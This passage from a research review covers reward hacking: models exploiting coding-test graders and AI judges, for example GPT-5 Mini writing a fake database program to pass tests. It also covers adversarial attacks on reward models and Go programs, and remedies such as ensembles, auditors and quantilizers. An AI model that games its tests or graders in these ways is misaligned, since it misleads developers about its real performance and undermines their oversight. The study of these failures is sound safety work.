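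All the models exploited most of the tasks at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

The researchers compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning. The exploit rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% relative to its earlier value. Across the pairs, it rose by an average of 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. Much of this training uses coding problems with automatic checks, so the models may have learned to exploit them. The trained models were also more capable, whereas some of the earlier models had failed at the more complicated tasks before they could exploit anything.

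Telling models not to use a specific exploit lowered the exploit rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. A vaguer instruction may have less effect. In a 2025 test by the nonprofit evaluator METR, cited by Rogero, the rate was 80% with or without the sentence "Please do not cheat."

### What the published rates count

The rates in these reports vary enormously, partly because they measure different things:

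| Report | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, SWE-bench Verified | All runs that passed by fitting code to the tests | At least 0.2% |
| Hamin and Edelman, security benchmark | All runs that succeeded by gaming the grader | At least 4.8% |
| Jain, SWE-bench Pro | Successful runs that retrieved a known fix | 63% |
| METR's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, cited by Rogero | Attempts to exploit one set of coding tasks, including failed ones | About 80% |

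Definitions of cheating also differ. NIST's *Background* defines it by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. According to Forkast, METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. A model that finds an answer online when no rule forbids it would be cheating under NIST's definition but perhaps not under METR's.

Whether cheating counts as success or failure can greatly change an evaluation's result. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reported a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure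 and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a panel of AI reviewers that rated their confidence from 1 to 10. NIST reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed the successful ones. This removes false alarms but can't recover the exploits that the panel missed, and nobody knows how many there were. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that both of its detection methods flagged many runs that contained no reward hacking.

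Companies also have some control over what outsiders publish. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies could remove private information or withdraw without the public knowing. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, therefore treats METR's cases as examples that don't show how common the behaviour is.

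### Do capable models need to find exploits by chance?

The policies trained by Lyu and colleagues exploited a judge's error only after the error had earned them many rewards. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, reports a similar result for Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained on coding problems with deliberately flawed tests. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many apparent exploits were real attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

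GPT-5 Mini read the tests and wrote a fake database program to satisfy them, without needing thousands of attempts to find it by chance. A capable agent may therefore work out in a single attempt an exploit that a small model would almost never produce. If a small model finds no exploit during training, that is weak evidence that a larger model won't find one.

Models with similar ability to find exploits can differ in how often they use them. EleutherAI also trained models on examples of exploits and then tested them on new kinds. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found them in about 35% of cases. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Comparisons of stronger and weaker models conflict. Rogero cites two in which more capable models generally cheated more, with exceptions for GPT models in one and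 Claude models in the other. In a third, more capable models cheated less.

In the controlled experiments, true scores often fell while proxy scores rose. Field reports can rarely show this, because most have no true score to compare with. Cursor's stricter tests come close to providing one. On those tests, a newer model did improve, but by less than half as much as its ordinary score suggested. Wahi's agent without its tax rules is a clearer case of real decline, and the decline came from a wrong label that the optimiser followed correctly.

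## Trials of remedies for AI evaluators

Developers can respond to exploits by making the evaluator harder to fool, letting the policy search less, or checking more often with the people or facts that the evaluator stands in for. Engineers do much the same with surrogates when they penalise uncertain predictions, use trust regions and run extra simulations. A remedy may remove a whole class of errors, but if it removes only the examples already found, training can find others.

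### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them will probably not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores of five reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose two answers get these scores:

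| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 3.8 | 3 | 3.7 |
| B | 9, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 3.8 | 2 | 0.3 |

One reward model greatly overrates answer B. The average treats the two answers as equal, while both of the more cautious rules prefer A.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a reward model of 7 billion parameters as the gold standard. In some runs they reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the gold score never declined under either cautious rule. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty on divergence prevented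 it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues got less encouraging results with real human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five language models from scratch, identical except for their random seeds, and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when one was used to pick the best of many answers, others built on the same language model tended to overrate that answer too.

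The five reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from the same language model. In one test, Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to compare selected summaries with the original policy's. The selected summary was better 85.3% of the time when a single reward model picked it, 87.3% when an ensemble built on one language model did, and 90% when an ensemble built on five language models did.

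Even in the more varied ensembles, the models shared some errors. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the chatbot training data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries in one task doubled in length. In another task, where the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances for error.

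All members of an ensemble learn from the same human comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on inputs far from those comparisons, which leaves no disagreement to penalise. An ensemble can therefore remove errors peculiar to one network but not errors that come from the shared data.

Ensembles also take more compute, because every member has to score every answer. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, such as giving one shared network several output layers, or averaging the weights of several reward models into one. Members that share most of a network are even less likely to make different mistakes.

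### Retraining on discovered exploits

Developers can also search for a reward model's errors and add them to its training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this without new human labels:

1. Train an attacker, which is a language model rewarded for answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores low.
2. Keep the answers that the target rates above the original policy's average and on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
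3. Pair each one with an ordinary answer, label the ordinary answer as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data.
4. Train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again.

The attack worked on three leading public reward models. In 79% to 100% of cases, human reviewers considered the attacker's answer worse than the alternative, although the reward model scored it higher. One model overrated answers that just repeated the request, another overrated long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third overrated answers without punctuation.

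After two rounds of retraining, a new attacker no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the test with a gold reward model, their best score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models hardly changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%, so that test would not have detected the benefit.

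Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacker's answers were too similar, so the reward model learned those particular examples too closely. Their attacker also depends on disagreement between two reward models, so it can't find an error that both make. It would probably have missed the preference for lists, for example.

### Training a detector alongside an attacker

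Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, left the reward model unchanged and trained a second network, the Auditor, to recognise exploits. It examines the reward model's internal activity, which can differ between two answers with the same score. Meanwhile a language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores without alerting the Auditor. When the researchers later train an ordinary policy, its reward is

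reward × A^γ,

where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how strict the rule is. In a test on answers with similarly high rewards, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an answer at the first value keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps 4%.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on three known faults: sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), needlessly long answers, and code written to game the tests. The table gives results for two of them, using a policy with 8 billion parameters.

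| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Code that games the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| No remedy | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| Penalty on divergence | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' retraining | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Retraining on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
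| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

Bukharin and colleagues' method left a good deal of sycophancy. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to the two reward models learning the same bias from their training data, so the attacker had no disagreement between them to look for. Retraining on the Hacker's answers worked better, but it happens only once, while the Auditor checks every answer throughout training.

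The Auditor corrects some related errors, but not all. In a separate set of runs, an Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced the average answer length from 347 to 178 tokens (words or pieces of words). It lowered the rate of gaming code tests only from 61% to 48%, while an Auditor trained on code lowered it to about 20%.

The method also needs access to the reward model's internal activity. Beigi and colleagues warn that it may not help when the human preferences are flawed. They keep the Auditor fixed during the policy's training because they expect an ordinary policy to search less aggressively than the Hacker did. This is a milder test than training a new attacker against the finished defence, as researchers did with KataGo.

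### Three defences for Go programs

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the ring trick. KataGo's developer had built the first by starting some of the program's practice games from ring positions, initially 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The defended program never lost to the original adversary. The researchers then trained that adversary further against it, using 8% as much computing as the defence had taken, and the adversary's win rate rose to 92%.

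A 2024 version of KataGo, trained on more of these positions, still lost 56% of its games to another ring adversary, even with 65,536 visits per move. A different adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits without using rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recapturing.

The second defence, which alternated between training an attacker and training the program for nine rounds, made attacks take more computing but did not prevent them. With a moderate amount of look-ahead, the final program won most games against every attacker from the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% as much computing as the defended program had needed. This adversary won 81% of games when the program's look-ahead was set to 512 visits,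 but only 4% at 4,096. The ninth attacker from the original rounds, trained with 26% as much computing as the program, won 42% even at 65,536 visits.

Replacing the network with a transformer, the third defence, also failed against an adversary trained specifically to beat it.

Most of the reliable attacks still captured rings, but they differed in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. A person who has learned to watch for rings can defend against all of them, whereas KataGo seems to have learned to stop only the kinds it had trained against. The defences therefore usually stopped the known attacks but not new variations on them.

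Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program secure. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so a faster way to find them would allow training on many more examples.

### Stopping early and staying close

The second group of remedies leaves the evaluator unchanged and limits the search. The simplest is early stopping, in which developers save the policy at intervals, measure the true score of each saved version and keep the best.

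Stopping early avoids the decline, but it can't recover improvements that the evaluator failed to reward. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, training with the answer key reached a higher accuracy than training with the judge did at its peak. In four of the 12 combinations of judge and policy that Wang tested, average accuracy was below its starting level at every check, though only slightly at its highest, so it would have been best not to train at all.

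Developers also need to know when to stop training, and the first signs that a judge is being fooled are a poor guide. Wang recorded when the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting level to 100%. In 33 of 42 runs, the accuracy of the policy's training answers peaked after that point. That peak is also unreliable, because much of the rise in accuracy came from the policy becoming less random. A developer would have to measure the true score on separate problems.

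A penalty on divergence from the starting policy works continuously, but it discourages good changes along with bad ones. For a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which considerably lowered the policy's final gold score. With a cautious ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably lower the score. In Beigi and colleagues' trial, the penalty lowered sycophancy by 13.8 percentage points but also lowered the helpfulness score by 9.1 points.

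As Kwa and colleagues proved, the penalty can also miss very rare answers with extremely high scores.

### Quantilizers

Another way to limit the search is to cap how much more likely any single answer can become. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes one such proposal, Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. It starts from a base policy that behaves in ordinary ways, ranks that policy's possible actions by proxy score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, a language model could write 1,000 answers and return one at random from the 100 that the reward model scores highest.

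No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. If the base policy causes an average harm of k that the proxy doesn't count, the quantilizer therefore causes an average harm of at most k/q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the guarantee as

average true score ≥ average proxy score − k/q.

Suppose that a base policy's proxy scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is correct except for one answer in 10,000, which does 1,000 points of harm that the proxy ignores. The average hidden harm is then k = 0.1. In the worst case, all the harmful answers have very high proxy scores:

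| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Greatest average harm | Guaranteed true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base policy) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | −7.33 |

A search that always took the highest-scoring answer could pick a harmful one every time and lose 1,000 points.

Best-of-10 sampling also makes no answer more than ten times as likely, but its average proxy score in this example would be 1.54, compared with 1.75 for the quantilizer with q = 0.1. A comment on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, recommends best-of-N as a simpler method that is almost as good. According to the comment, Taylor's important result is that no method can offer a better guarantee when we know only that the base policy's average loss is limited.

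The simple guarantee holds only if the proxy never underrates an action. In Carey's example, half of the base policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 points and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, so the base policy looks safe, but the actions with the highest proxy scores might all be harmful. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, imitating the base policy is the only approach with a guarantee.

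The cap also applies only to a single choice. If an agent uses q = 0.1 separately for each of ten actions in a row, a harmful sequence can become 10^10 times as likely. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

A quantilizer also can do few things that the base policy almost never does. If the base policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, q must be around one in a million to make success likely, and the limit on harm is then a million times the base policy's average.

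Carey tried quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but got its reward for leaning forward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. Carey's quantilizers instead learned to imitate the recordings of human play that scored highest on the flawed rewards.

The quantilizers achieved higher true scores than the reinforcement learning agents in all three games. But imitating all the recordings did somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the games. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and that one imitated the top 1%. The theory gave a guarantee only for a pinball game, one of the two where imitation won. Carey points out that the guarantee assumes an exact quantilizer, while the ones tested had to learn from a limited number of recordings.

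Sampling many answers and discarding most of them takes a lot of compute, so developers would prefer to train a policy directly to behave like a quantilizer. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls such training an open problem.

### Fresh human labels

The third group of remedies collects new data from the target. People can label the current policy's answers during training, and developers can retrain the reward model on these labels. The new examples then cover the policy's current behavior, including any exploits it has started to use. New recordings of the improved policy helped Jiang and colleagues' robots in the same way.

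The difficulty is the time people would need to label the answers. A run of 150 steps in Wang's experiment produced 9,600 answers. If a person needed two minutes for each, labelling them all would take 320 hours. Lyu and colleagues' runs of 300 steps produced 76,800 answers, which would take 2,560 hours to label at the same rate. Both were small experiments with short mathematical solutions.

Labelling a random sample takes much less work and is often enough to notice a common exploit. If 10% of the policy's answers use the exploit, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% do, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. These figures assume that the person labelling recognises the exploit, which isn't certain when the policy has learned to write convincing mistakes.

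Human labels are also noisy. Coste and colleagues report that annotators typically agree with each other 60% to 75% of the time. Suppose each annotator independently picks the worse of two answers 25% of the time, so two annotators agree 62.5% of the time. If a new policy is truly better on 60% of requests, annotators will prefer it on only 55%. Its lead looks half as large, so measuring it takes about four times as many comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues warn that, for similar reasons, human evaluation can easily miss a small loss of quality.

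They also mention a 2016 proposal to search for answers on which people and the reward model disagree, and to train on those. This would find errors that all reward models share, which their own attacker can't find. They avoided it because having people check the attacker's answers would be expensive and difficult. Their method instead assumes that the attacker's answer is worse. It needed people only to test the result, with four annotators judging 50 samples per method.

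For some tasks, new labels are almost impossible to get. A person may be unable to judge a long technical argument, or the consequences of advice may take years to appear.

### Checks that can be verified exactly

A program can compare a final answer with an answer key using very little computation, even when the policy writes many answers. Kenton and colleagues' policy and Wang's larger policy both did better with the key than with a judge, without a better reward model or a limit on the search.

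But an exact check covers only part of what people want. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that checking only the final answer doesn't test how the policy reached it, so a policy can guess or invent its reasoning. On a yes-or-no question, a guess gets the full reward half the time. Tests for code also miss some faults, such as the bug that o4-mini left in place. If the target includes sound reasoning or working software, the answer key or test suite is still an approximate model of it, even though it scores each item exactly.

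Exact checks also make an AI judge's errors easy to find, because a program can flag every wrong answer the judge accepts. Bukharin and colleagues describe earlier work that used such checks to train a judge against an attacker, but only on tasks such as school mathematics. Developers can therefore improve a judge most easily on tasks where they could use the exact check instead. Summaries, advice and creative writing have no answer key for training the policy or correcting its judge.

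### Should an agent aim at a high grade at all?

Adam Gleave and co-authors argue in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that exploitable evaluators threaten much of AI safety research. Most plans for making a powerful AI system safe rely on helper systems, such as a reward model used to train it. If the main system can exploit its helpers, these plans may fail. Safety researchers had often assumed that this vulnerability would disappear as systems improved, but superhuman Go programs were still easy to exploit.

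One reply is that an evaluator only needs to withstand the search it actually faces. Bukharin and colleagues' results partly support this. In their test with a gold reward model, the dedicated attacker fooled the ordinary reward model on 99% of requests, while a policy trained normally for three times the optimal duration did so on only 8%. The policy's answers were often still good, with minor faults such as too much formatting. Lyu and colleagues' policy likewise never exploited absurd answers that it hardly ever wrote.

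However, normal training fooled most of Wang's judges within a few dozen steps, without an attacker. GPT-5 Mini's fake database program suggests that the search can also become stronger as models improve. To rely on this reply, developers would have to know both where their evaluator is wrong and how well their policy can search for those errors.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, questions the design itself in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022). Developers who want an AI system to make diamonds could build an agent that looks for plans that a grader scores highly. A plan that fools the grader into giving a high score would then meet the agent's goal even if it produced no diamonds. An agent that wants diamonds would also have to estimate how many each plan will produce, but it has a reason to avoid plans that fool its estimate, because they would get it no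 diamonds.

The first design needs an extremely reliable grader. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible plans, and the grader must not greatly overrate any that the agent might find. Turner thinks developers should avoid creating this problem instead of trying to solve it. The objection applies to agents that aim for a high grade, and it doesn't rule out using grades to train an agent that ends up with a different aim.

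Critics reply that developers would still have to give the agent the right aim. If training leaves it wanting something slightly different from diamonds, it will pursue that instead, and it will be in conflict with the developers rather than with a grader. Turner's supporters answer that the first design has this difficulty too, since developers must both build a good grader and make the agent aim at its scores. Even if they do both, the agent will want high scores rather than diamonds.

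Critics also object that any agent that plans has to compare plans by some estimate, so it will tend to choose plans it overrates. Turner doesn't propose giving up planning, and an agent that wants diamonds could double-check a plan that looks too good. But the agent would decide for itself which plans are suspicious, and it might accept as clever a plan that its developers consider an exploit.

EleutherAI's comparison of two models suggests that a model's ability to exploit an evaluator can vary independently of its inclination to do so. If so, an agent could be capable without aiming at its grader's errors.

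Training on an exploitable evaluator may make such an agent harder to produce. When Beigi and colleagues trained their Hacker only to game code tests, its sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. If exploiting one evaluator makes a policy more likely to exploit others, developers who follow Turner's advice would still need training rewards that are hard to exploit.
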